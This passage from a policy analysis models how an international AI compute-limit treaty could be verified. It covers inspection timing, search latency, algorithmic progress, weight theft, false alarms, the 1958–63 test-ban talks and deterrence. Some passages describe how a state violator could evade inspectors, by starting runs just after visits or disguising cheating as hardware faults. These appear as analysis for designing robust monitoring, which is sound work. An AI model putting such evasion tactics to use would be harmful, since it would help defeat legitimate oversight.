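Many of these runs fit between two inspections. Suppose that inspectors visit at a regular interval P, that they always recognise a forbidden run in progress, and that they find nothing once it is over. If a run of length d starts at a random moment and d is shorter than P, the chance that a visit falls within it is

D = d/P

| Length of the run | Yearly visits | Quarterly visits | Monthly visits |
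|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.8% | 3% | 10% |
| 29 days | 8% | 32% | 95% |
| 9.5 months | 79% | 100% | 100% |

If inspectors recognise a run in progress only with probability h, the chance for a short run becomes h × d/P. A longer run spans several visits. Write its length as k full intervals plus a remainder r, so that it meets either k visits or k + 1. Then

D = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − h × r/P)

For the 9.5-month run with quarterly visits, k is 3 and r is about 15 days. If inspectors have a 50% chance of recognising the run at each visit, D is 89%.

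All of this assumes that the violator starts at random, which favours the inspectors. A violator who knows the timetable will start just after a visit, and any run shorter than P will then escape detection. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting at random times, with the same average number of visits a year. The chance of at least one visit during the run is then 1 − e^(−d/P), which for the 29-day run is 8% with yearly visits, 27% with quarterly ones and 61% with monthly ones. With monthly visits, random timing reduces the nominal detection probability by a third, but it leaves the violator no start date that guarantees escape.

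### Where the clock starts

The same exponential formula describes any search with a constant chance of success, such as a hunt for hidden sites that relies on tips and satellite images. Let λ be the chance of detection per month. Divide a period T into m short pieces. The violator escapes in each piece with probability 1 − λT/m, and in all of them with probability (1 − λT/m)ᵐ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the pieces get shorter. The mean delay until detection, τ, is 1/λ, so

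D(T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

If the mean delay is 12 months, the chance of detecting a one-month training run on an existing cluster before it ends is 1 − e^(−1/12), or 8%. If the violator first has to divert chips and spend 12 months building a site for the same training run, the project lasts 13 months, and an equally good search has a 1 − e^(−13/12), or 66%, chance of detecting it before it ends.

The difference depends on the rules as much as on the violator. Secretly building a data center counts as the start of a violation only if the agreement requires owners to register it. Otherwise, inspectors could photograph the site for a year and have no violation to report until training began. An approval requirement also makes the violation start earlier. MIRI's draft requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, so an unapproved run on 1,000 H100s breaks the rules after seven hours. If the draft contained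 only its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same run would be legal for its first 29 days.

Chips that predate the agreement are the difficult case. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can leak out, the search for hidden capacity is needed only when a state joins. But the danger is also greatest then. The owner of a secret cluster commits the first violation by leaving it off the declaration and can start training the same day, so V is just the training time.

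Fixed delays shorten the time available for the search. If confirming a detection and deciding how to respond take two months, the search has 11 months to find the 13-month project, and the probability of finding it in time falls from 66% to 60%. If the response takes another three months, the probability falls to 49%. For the one-month run, it is zero in both cases.

A constant chance of detection is a simplification, since a building site is probably easier to notice than a finished building with its doors shut. If the chance varies, one adds up the phases:

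D = 1 − e^(−(T₁/τ₁ + T₂/τ₂ + …))

If the mean delay is six months during a year of construction and 24 months during the month of training, D is 87%. A mean delay is also a poor target for a monitoring body. If the body would never find some sites, the mean is infinite, but the probability of detection by a given date is still defined. Under the simple formula, a 95% chance of detection by a deadline T requires a mean delay of no more than a third of T.

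### The same model for less compute

The table of training times holds for a fixed number of FLOP, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this factor at roughly 2 to 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3, and adds that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so a given budget can achieve almost four times as much each year.

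These sources agree partly because the factor of three usually comes from a single 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, so the reports that quote it are not independent measurements. That figure also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements in post-training, the shorter stages that follow, contribute a further factor of three. The highest estimates appear in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which gives published estimates from 3 to 60.

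Direct comparisons don't narrow this down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with about the same amount of compute and found that capability improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

The spread matters a great deal for latency. For example, a violator with 1,000 H100s would have to run them for eight years to train a model that today needs 10²⁶ FLOP.

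| Yearly fall in required compute | FLOP needed after two years | Training time on 1,000 H100s | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 80 days | 15 months |
| 9 times (3 × 3) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 36 days | 13 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 19 hours | 7 months |

Quarterly inspections would be ample at the top of this table and almost worthless at the bottom.

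Small projects may well gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefit depends on scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so the apparently steady improvement may be largely a result of bigger runs. If so, a project limited to 1,000 chips could not expect a threefold gain every year. The paper's evidence on this point is partly extrapolation, and I would not base a treaty on it, but it weakens the case for assuming the worst rows of the table.

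### Weights that already exist

Stolen insights can suddenly shorten a training run. If improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a project that steals two years of them needs a ninth of the compute, so a nine-month run takes one month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such insights harder to protect than model weights, because the insights are spread across code, documents and the memories of staff, and can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

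Anyone who steals a model's weights does not need time to train it. A leading model's weights fill a file of about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second transfers in a little over two hours. Copying the file would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission in April that the motive to steal was also growing. He said that leading models had begun to give an advantage in cyberattacks, and that China could test Anthropic's Mythos only by stealing it, because the model was not open to outsiders.

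A thief also needs far less hardware than a developer. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that has deleted every copy of a model cannot prove this to others. For a dangerous model that already exists, V is therefore close to zero, and a limit on training cannot prevent its use. Monitors would have to watch what chips run, including chips in clusters far too small to register.

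Existing weights can also be trained further. MIRI's draft caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its general limit. A thousand H100s can reach that cap in three days, and the sixteen H100s that the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility can reach it in six months. Post-training runs of this size are the hardest case for any deadline because they combine a short V with a small cluster.

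### Would a hidden project be slow?

Inspectors may, however, have a long time to find a hidden project, because one with little compute would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project considers a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a scenario where the world has 200 million. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% of the research compute. The forecasters expect it to advance very slowly, since developers need compute both to train models and to test ideas. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that even 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

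The size of the hidden stock is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

One reader of the scenario asked why such a project should need more than ten years for work that the leading companies would otherwise have finished in one. In the scenario the pause begins in 2030, and without it superintelligence arrives in 2031. The project's answer was the gap in compute, and a rough calculation shows both its force and its weak point. One year of research on 100 million chips is 100 million chip-years. With 500,000 chips, the same amount of computation takes 200 years. If better algorithms make each chip-year worth a times more every year, the time t follows from

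(aᵗ − 1) / ln a = 200

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match one year of open research |
|---|---|
| none | 200 years |
| 1.3 times | 15 years |
| 1.6 times | 10 years |
| 2 times | 7 years |
| 3 times | 5 years |

So "more than a decade" is plausible if the hidden project's algorithms improve by no more than about 60% a year, and wrong by half if they improve threefold. In the same discussion, a member of the project imagined a hidden effort of 100,000 chips gaining a factor of 10 to 100 over about ten years, which is 26% to 58% a year. That was for a different scenario, but it fits the slow rows. (With 1.5% of the chips, or three million, the same arithmetic gives six to nine years at gains of 1.6 and 1.3 times, so the forecasters' own model must be more pessimistic about small projects than this one.)

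The dispute is therefore about how fast a hidden project's algorithms improve. The project can copy published research, and in the scenario companies have to publish theirs. This is one reason the forecasters want permitted AI to advance through more chips, which a secret project can't copy, and want regulators to hold back algorithmic research. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow such research by more than a factor of two, because governments take a long time to notice a new technique and agree on a response.

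A hidden project might also make its own discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware needed to develop them. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. This is a serious objection, but the study counts innovations without weighing their importance, and a discovery that took little compute may be useful only in a large training run. The study also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubles each year, so a fixed stock of chips would gradually become insufficient for such work.

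The chips may wear out before training finishes. A third reader understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right and the project can't replace them, only the training run in the bottom row of the table would finish in time.

Slow progress gives inspectors more years to find a secret project, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The same reader put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70% in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. If 70% is spread over ten years at a constant rate, the mean delay is 8.3 years and the chance of detection in any one year is 11%. That would be respectable against a project that needs 15 years, but poor against one that needs five.

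The argument also concerns superintelligence, which is a much more distant goal than breaking a training limit. At the speed assumed above, 500,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 83 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP in two months. The danger of such a training run depends on what other developers are doing. The forecasters think a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while permitted AI keeps advancing, but might gain one if the rest of the world had stopped. A strict halt therefore needs faster detection than a managed slowdown, even if the violator has the same chips.

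### Setting the size and the deadline together

A monitoring body can't choose the significant violation first and look for a convenient deadline afterwards, because the size of the run determines how much time there is. It would have to start from the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model, work out V for the largest cluster that a violator could plausibly use on each route, and subtract R. What remains is T, the latest useful moment of detection. For a detection probability D, the simple search formula then gives the longest acceptable mean delay:

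τ = T / −ln(1 − D)

Suppose the significant violation is a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the violator has 10,000 H100s, and the target detection probability is 90%. The response times in the table are assumptions: one week where inspectors are already on site, and three months where governments have to act against a hidden site.

| Route | Violation time | Response time | Time left for detection | Longest mean delay |
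|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cluster | 29 days | 7 days | 22 days | 10 days |
| Secret site built after the agreement | 13 months | 3 months | 10 months | 4.3 months |
| Secret site built before the agreement | 29 days | 3 months | none | impossible |

The delays in the last column cover the whole of L, including confirmation and the decision. For the declared cluster, continuous metering could plausibly meet the ten-day target if the later steps don't use up the time. No search can meet the target in the bottom row. The alternatives are to search for old chips before the agreement allows anything that depends on having found them, or to accept late discovery, which may still lead to punishment.

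Governments can also lengthen V by capping the size of clusters, since a run takes ten times as long on 10,000 chips as on 100,000. Raising the size of run that counts as a significant violation also lengthens V, but only because the body stops trying to detect smaller runs.

Any such target has an expiry date. If the required compute falls by a factor a each year, a training time V₀ shrinks to a given minimum V* after

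t = ln(V₀/V*) / ln a

years. A model that takes 9.5 months on 10,000 H100s today gives quarterly inspectors at least three visits. At a factor of three, its training time drops below three months after a year and a half-month more, and at a factor of six after about eight months. Lowering the FLOP threshold in step keeps the limit aimed at the same capability, but does nothing about the shorter run, so the deadline has to tighten as well.

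Faster training barely changes the chance of detecting secret construction. If training time falls from 29 days to three, a 13-month project still takes more than 12 months. The risk is that the violator will use the saving to build a smaller site, which is harder to find.

A fixed annual review would be too slow at the higher rates of progress, so the agreement should also name events that trigger a review. The obvious one is a measured fall in the compute needed for a reference capability, and one commenter on the AI Futures scenario wanted algorithmic efficiency to be the plan's main trigger. A theft of weights, a leak of important training methods or the discovery of a large stock of undeclared chips would also justify a review. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and require only a small number of states to consent so that changes can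 happen quickly.

Compute limits can't be revised forever. Barnett expects that they would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and he regards algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months.

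## False alarms and false accusations

A monitoring body with short deadlines has to test often and act on weak evidence, and both produce alarms about parties that did nothing wrong. People use "false alarm rate" for at least four numbers, which can differ enormously within the same system.

### Four rates

Suppose inspectors test each of 1,000 data centers once a month, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. They would carry out 12,000 tests a year and get about 120 false alarms.

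If one of the thousand sites carries out a forbidden run during the year and the tests have a 90% chance of finding it, inspectors can expect 0.9 genuine alarms among about 121. This means 99.3% of alarms are false, even though the test is wrong about innocent sites only 1% of the time. Most alarms are false because the base rate of violations is so low, with thousands of tests of innocent sites for every one that falls on a violation.

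Nobody can calculate the fourth number, false accusations, from the test alone, because it depends on how well the body investigates its alarms.

The share of alarms that are genuine follows from Bayes' rule:

genuine share = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × α]

Here α is the false alarm probability, h is the chance that a test detects a violation in progress, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of tests run during a violation (1 in 12,000 in the example). In the table, h is always 90%.

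| False alarm probability per test | False alarms a year | Genuine share, one violation a year | Genuine share, one violation in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.001% | 0.12 | 88% | 43% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the regime has about one false alarm a year, and 43% of its alarms are real. Lowering the false alarm rate while keeping the detection probability at 90%, as in the table, requires a better instrument. If inspectors only raise the alarm threshold on the existing instrument, going from 1% to 0.01% cuts the detection probability from 90% to 46% (with normally distributed errors), and only 28% of alarms are real.

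Continuous testing increases the number of false alarms again. Hourly tests of 1,000 sites add up to 8.8 million a year, which would produce 876 false alarms at a probability of 0.01% per test. Tests every five minutes would produce about 10,500 a year, or 29 a day. Getting back to 1.2 a year at that frequency would require a false alarm probability of about 1 in 88 million per test. Confirming that probability directly would take about 2,500 site-years of innocent operation without an alarm. Kimpson's experiment included 28 minutes of declared inference.

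This overstates the problem somewhat, because successive tests are not independent. An unusual but legal job that runs for six hours could trigger 72 five-minute alarms, and one phone call might resolve them all. It makes more sense to count separate incidents and limit false alarms per site per year. If each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, 1,000 sites produce ten a year on average, however often the meters report. The anytime-valid test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated gives this kind of guarantee, but it needs more evidence before it raises an alarm, which increases latency.

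### From anomaly to accusation

An alarm should start an investigation, and arms control has a fairly standard sequence for that. The monitoring body first sends the owner a query, asking for an explanation of the anomaly and supporting records. If the answer is unconvincing, the body demands a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. It considers a formal charge only after that inspection.

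According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a world without nuclear weapons would need such steps because some discrepancy in the accounts would be inevitable, even in states that complied faithfully. Challenge inspections would be a crucial supplement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would also authorise on-site inspections of events that remote sensors detect, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the treaty is not on track to enter into force.

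The figures below show what a ladder could do with the 120 false alarms from the example. The percentages and times are invented.

| Stage | Innocent cases that go further | Real cases that go further | False cases left per year | Real cases left per year | Days since the violation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | – | – | 120 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Query | 10% | 90% | 12 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Challenge inspection | 5% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.65 | 29 |
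| Hearing and formal charge | 10% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 43 |

The regime now makes a false accusation about once in 17 years, and 91% of its accusations are correct. The tradeoff is that it accuses only 58% of violators, though 90% set off an alarm, and takes six weeks to do so. If a violation happens only once in ten years, about half of all accusations are still false after three rounds of checking.

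Each stage multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of its two percentages. The query multiplies them by 9, the inspection by 16 and the hearing by 9, which turns odds of 1 to 133 into roughly 10 to 1. But this works only if each stage adds new evidence, because a panel that rereads the inspectors' file will mostly repeat their mistakes.

Some innocent parties would also fail every stage for the same reason. The operator of a data center that does secret military work can't explain an odd power reading or hand over its logs, and will try to keep inspectors out, as a violator would. False accusations would therefore fall mainly on such sites, where they are most likely to provoke a government.

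Time is a more immediate problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s completes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so the run would finish on the day the inspection ends. The body could send the query and prepare the inspection at the same time, or require the owner to suspend the suspicious job until somebody has explained it. Even if each of the 120 false alarms stopped a whole site for one week, and 12 of them for three weeks more, suspension would take up only 156 of 52,000 site-weeks, or 0.3% of capacity. A training run can resume from its last saved version. Suspension would do more harm at a site that serves customers, so the rule should cover only the suspicious job where inspectors can separate it from the rest.

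Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear arms control, calls for a rapid challenge process with graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of mutual market access. Daley writes that a monitoring body has "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

A government can also fail to demand the inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and reports that states tend not to invoke formal challenges against a violator with a great-power patron. The paper gives no count, but the effect on the ladder could be large. If half of all justified challenges were never made, the share of violators who face a charge would fall from 58% to 29%. The paper proposes automatic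 triggers, so that an anomaly in computing use leads to an inspection without any state accusing another. In the example, such a trigger would work best after the query, where it would cause 12 needless inspections a year instead of 120.

### What each error costs, and to whom

Whether 120 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on who has to deal with them. An inspectorate could easily send 120 queries. Each site has an 11% chance of receiving at least one in a year, which its owner might tolerate as paperwork. A country with 400 of the 1,000 sites would receive 48 queries and about five challenge inspections a year despite having done nothing wrong, and its parliament might well see them as a pattern of harassment.

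An inspection can expose a state's secrets even when it finds no violation. According to Daley, inspectors who check a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Later analysis of stored data may reveal more than anyone expected at the time. He argues that this can become a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears exposure, and the other side, left with more doubt, demands more access. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, since a program that is good at finding forbidden runs can also uncover secrets well.

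A false formal accusation may lead the accused to retaliate or leave the agreement, and the agreement may collapse if enough others believe the accused. Iraq is an example of both a missed violation and a false accusation. Inspectors missed its secret nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded over banned weapons stocks that turned out not to exist.

False alarms also lead people to ignore alarms. In the example with 120 false alarms a year, an official who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.3% of the time.

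A miss, on the other hand, may let a violator finish a dangerous model or gain a lead that the agreement was meant to prevent. To compare the two, let C_M be the cost of ignoring a real violation and C_F the cost of acting against an innocent party. If p is the probability of a violation given all the evidence, acting has the lower expected cost when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

or

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

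An action is justified at a violation probability of only 0.1% if taking it wrongly would do a thousandth as much harm as missing a violation. The probability must exceed 50% if the two harms are equal, and about 91% if the wrongful action would do ten times as much harm. This is why there is a ladder of responses. A query does little harm, so weak evidence justifies it, whereas a formal charge could end the agreement and so needs much stronger evidence.

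The same rule determines where to set the alarm on an instrument. Each possible setting has an expected cost per test of

b × C_M × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × C_F × α

The cost is smallest at the reading where the evidence is just strong enough to justify acting. By Bayes' rule, this is where the reading is more likely under a violation than under compliance by a factor of (C_F / C_M) × (1 − b) / b. If readings follow a normal distribution, and a violation shifts them by m standard deviations, the factor for a reading x is e^(mx − m²/2). Setting the two equal gives the best threshold:

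x* = m/2 + (1/m) × ln[(C_F / C_M) × (1 − b) / b]

The table uses the shift of 3.3 standard deviations from the plutonium example and assumes that one in a thousand tested sites is in violation.

| One miss is as costly as | Act if the probability of a violation exceeds | Best false alarm probability | Resulting detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 100 false alarms | 1% | 1% | 83% |
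| 10 false alarms | 9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 0.01% | 32% |

The IAEA's old planning figure of a 5% false alarm rate therefore suits an alarm that leads only to further checks, but it would be reckless as a standard for accusations. The base rate of violations matters as much as the harm from each kind of error. If violations are ten times rarer, the best setting moves down one row in the table.

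Nobody can estimate C_M and C_F with much confidence, and the parties would disagree about them. A state tends to consider a miss very harmful when it thinks of its rival's data centers, and a false alarm very harmful when it thinks of its own. If the same rule applies to both states, each has to weigh its interests as the monitor against its interests as the monitored party, which should moderate its demands. The formula can't resolve the disagreement, but a negotiator who insists on a 0.01% false alarm probability can use it to see how many misses that implies.

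### Excuses and explanations

Hardware faults also make violations easier to hide. If a chip's fingerprint fails to match its training record, the cause may be forbidden training, a flipped bit in memory or a bug in the inspectors' software, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. A violator who knows this can choose a method of cheating that resembles a common fault.

A violator can weaken the evidence against it by making a violation look like a common fault. By Bayes' rule, if 90% of violators and 1% of innocent sites show a certain anomaly, observing it multiplies the odds of guilt by 90. If 90% of violators instead show what looks like a fault that 30% of innocent sites have, the factor is only 3.

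Counting faults over time recovers some of the lost evidence. If an honest site averages two unexplained mismatches a year, and they occur independently, it has a 0.45% chance of seven or more in a year. If a violator's forbidden run adds an average of six mismatches, the chance of reaching seven rises to 69%. Inspectors could therefore excuse individual mismatches but demand a visit after the seventh in a year. Among 1,000 honest sites, this rule would cause four or five needless visits a year.

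A violator can also use the allowance to work out how much cheating is likely to go unnoticed. Someone whose cheating causes only two extra mismatches a year has an 11% chance of triggering the visit. The calculation depends on the normal fault rate, which the parties would have to measure before the agreement starts, preferably on both sides' equipment. They would also need to agree on who investigates a fault, what records the owner must keep, and what happens if the records are gone. Otherwise, every investigation can end without a conclusion.

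The opposite worry is that officials will accept poor excuses for real violations, or invent them. The officials who read the evidence may have negotiated the agreement and want it to succeed. They may depend on the accused company for their own country's AI industry, or fear the crisis that an accusation would cause. They can dismiss a violation without lying, because most anomalies are innocent and another innocent explanation sounds plausible. If officials at each of three successive stages wrongly dismiss 20% of the real violations they receive, they will dismiss 49% overall.

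Rules can make it harder for officials to ignore anomalies by setting what happens when nobody decides. A query might turn into an inspection automatically after seven days unless a named official closes the case and gives written reasons. Investigators could also reopen closed cases as anomalies accumulate at a site. Officials would still have to use judgment, but there would be a record of who closed each case and why.

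### Earthquakes or bombs

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, and ambiguous alarms were one of the main obstacles. An underground explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so the first movement at every distant seismograph should be upward. In an earthquake, it is downward at some stations. With small events, background noise can hide the first movement, and analysts then can't tell a bomb from an earthquake.

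Experts from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 with data from a single contained underground nuclear test. Their report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, that without inspections, a violator's deep underground tests "could always be claimed to have been earthquakes". The remedy was to inspect the unidentified events of five kilotons or more and a random selection of smaller ones. Even then, proving that an event was a nuclear test might require drilling many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

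Within months, in 1959, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney used new test data to raise the estimate of false alarms to between 700 and 3,000 a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number for those two countries was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when there were about 7,500, and he had underestimated both the planned network's capability and the strength of the signal from an explosion.

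The two sides also disagreed about what should count as an alarm. The Soviet Union wanted to inspect only events with positive signs of an explosion. The Western delegates said that no such signs existed, and wanted the right to inspect any event that nobody could positively identify as an earthquake. Strict criteria could miss a real explosion. In December 1961, the United States set off a three-kiloton device, GNOME, about 350 metres down in New Mexico. Seismologists calculated its depth as 130 kilometres, so the Soviet proposal would have classed it as an earthquake. The explosion was also outside the area that inspectors would have had the right to search.

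Negotiators compromised on a quota of inspections, then argued over how large it should be. The dates and offers below come from Richards and Zavales and from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | American demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

The original figure of 20 inspections had some technical basis, since it was meant to cover about 30% of unidentified events. The later numbers owed more to politics. In a White House recording from August 1962 (Naftali 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*), President Kennedy says he understood that his defense secretary would be satisfied with six inspections instead of 12 to 20. Much of the meeting was about what leading senators would accept. In 1963, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested three inspections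 anywhere in the Soviet Union plus two in the Kurile Islands, a remote area with 38% of Soviet earthquakes and no important military sites. He wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that this would provide "essentially the same deterrent" as five inspections anywhere. Daley concludes that the figures of three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

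The difference between three and seven can be put into numbers. American data from 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union had 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above the magnitude then under discussion. Suppose there were 12, all earthquakes, plus some secret tests that looked the same. Suppose also that inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test on the spot.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of inspecting at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
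|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 54% |
| 5 | 68% | 96% |

Seven inspections are clearly better on these assumptions. But with 100 unidentified earthquakes, the low end of Romney's range, the chance of catching a single test would have been 3% with three inspections and 7% with seven, both poor. With almost no unidentified earthquakes, as turned out to be the case, three inspections would have been plenty. The uncertainty about the number of false alarms mattered far more than the number of inspections the leaders were arguing about.

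The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology did a lot to prevent a full ban, although Soviet fear of spying and opposition in the US Senate also contributed. For AI monitoring, the episode is a reason to measure false alarms at real data centers before negotiators commit to a number. An estimate based on a few laboratory recordings could be as far off as Romney's was, either too high or too low.

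### When the response is sabotage

Without an agreement, an alarm may lead straight to an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance through superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other well enough for this to work.

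In Arnold's example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, but American officials conclude that it is racing ahead and activate their sabotage plans. In his example of a false negative, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. He thinks both errors are likely because chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress. DeepSeek-R1, which needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and development spread over many laboratories is harder to watch. Spying on a rival's progress can itself cause a crisis, since the same operation could also steal the rival's methods.

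A state that suspects a rival is close to a breakthrough can attack or wait for better information. If it believes that the rival's monopoly would be 20 times as bad as a needless attack, including the retaliation, then by the formula above it should attack once the probability of a breakthrough exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At that threshold, about 19 out of 20 such attacks would hit a rival that was not about to break through. Waiting is better if clearer evidence will arrive in time, but fast progress removes that option. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to think this way and tries to strike first.

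MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises MAIM's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Arnold. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that a race to superintelligence has this problem with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM reduces it through talks about red lines, verification and a series of escalating steps short of a major attack. They also expect the decisive phase, in which AI systems do AI research on their own, to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both sides, and directs the center that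 funds it.

They are probably right that the danger comes from the race itself. But escalating sabotage differs from a process that moves from a query to a charge. The rival learns from each attack how worried the other side is, but the attack does little to establish whether the rival has done anything. An innocent cloud project would still suffer the early attacks. The verification that Hendrycks and Khoja want to add could reduce false alarms. In Arnold's example, a register of chips and one inspection of the new data centers might be enough to explain the stockpile.

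## Whether probable detection deters

Monitoring that misses some violations can still protect a training limit if the risk of getting caught deters potential violators. The risk needed to deter them depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a state is considering a forbidden training run. It gains G if nobody finds out. If the monitoring body catches it in time, it gains nothing and suffers a loss L, such as sanctions or the end of its chip imports. Complying counts as zero. With a probability p of getting caught, the expected value of cheating is

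(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, which makes complying the better choice, when

p > G / (G + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general, and the loss and gain affect it only through their ratio.

| Loss, compared with the gain | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 4 times the gain | above 20% |
| equal to the gain | above 50% |
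| a tenth of the gain | above 91% |
| a hundredth of the gain | above 99% |

If the punishment would harm a violator four times as much as success would benefit them, a system that catches slightly more than one violator in five is enough to deter. If the benefit of success is ten times the harm of punishment, the system has to catch more than ten in eleven.

The argument depends on four assumptions, each open to doubt: the state knows p, its gain has a limit, punishment follows detection, and governments weigh risks like this at all.

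The formula should use the violator's chance of suffering the consequences, which is lower than the chance of setting off an alarm. In the invented example of an investigation in stages, 90% of violators triggered an alarm but only 58% faced a formal charge. If the punishment is half as bad for the violator as success is good, the threshold is 67%, so that system wouldn't deter anyone, even though its alarm rate is above the threshold.

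False accusations raise the threshold because they make compliance less attractive. If a compliant state has a chance α of a false accusation that costs it F, the condition becomes

p > (G + αF) / (G + L)

If the punishment is four times the gain and is the same for the guilty and the falsely accused, a 10% chance of a false accusation raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 20% to 28%.

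### Before or after the model is finished

Early detection denies the violator its gain, while late detection can only punish. Let p₁ be the chance of detection while there is still time to stop the project, and p₂ the chance of detection after the model is finished. In the late case the state keeps G but suffers a loss L₂. Cheating doesn't pay if

p₁ × (G + L) + p₂ × L₂ > G

If a secret cluster predates the agreement and finishes its run in 29 days, before other governments can respond, then p₁ is zero and deterrence depends entirely on punishment. If the penalty L₂ is four times the gain, a 25% chance of late discovery is enough to deter. If L₂ is only half the gain, even certain discovery won't deter, because the state still comes out ahead.

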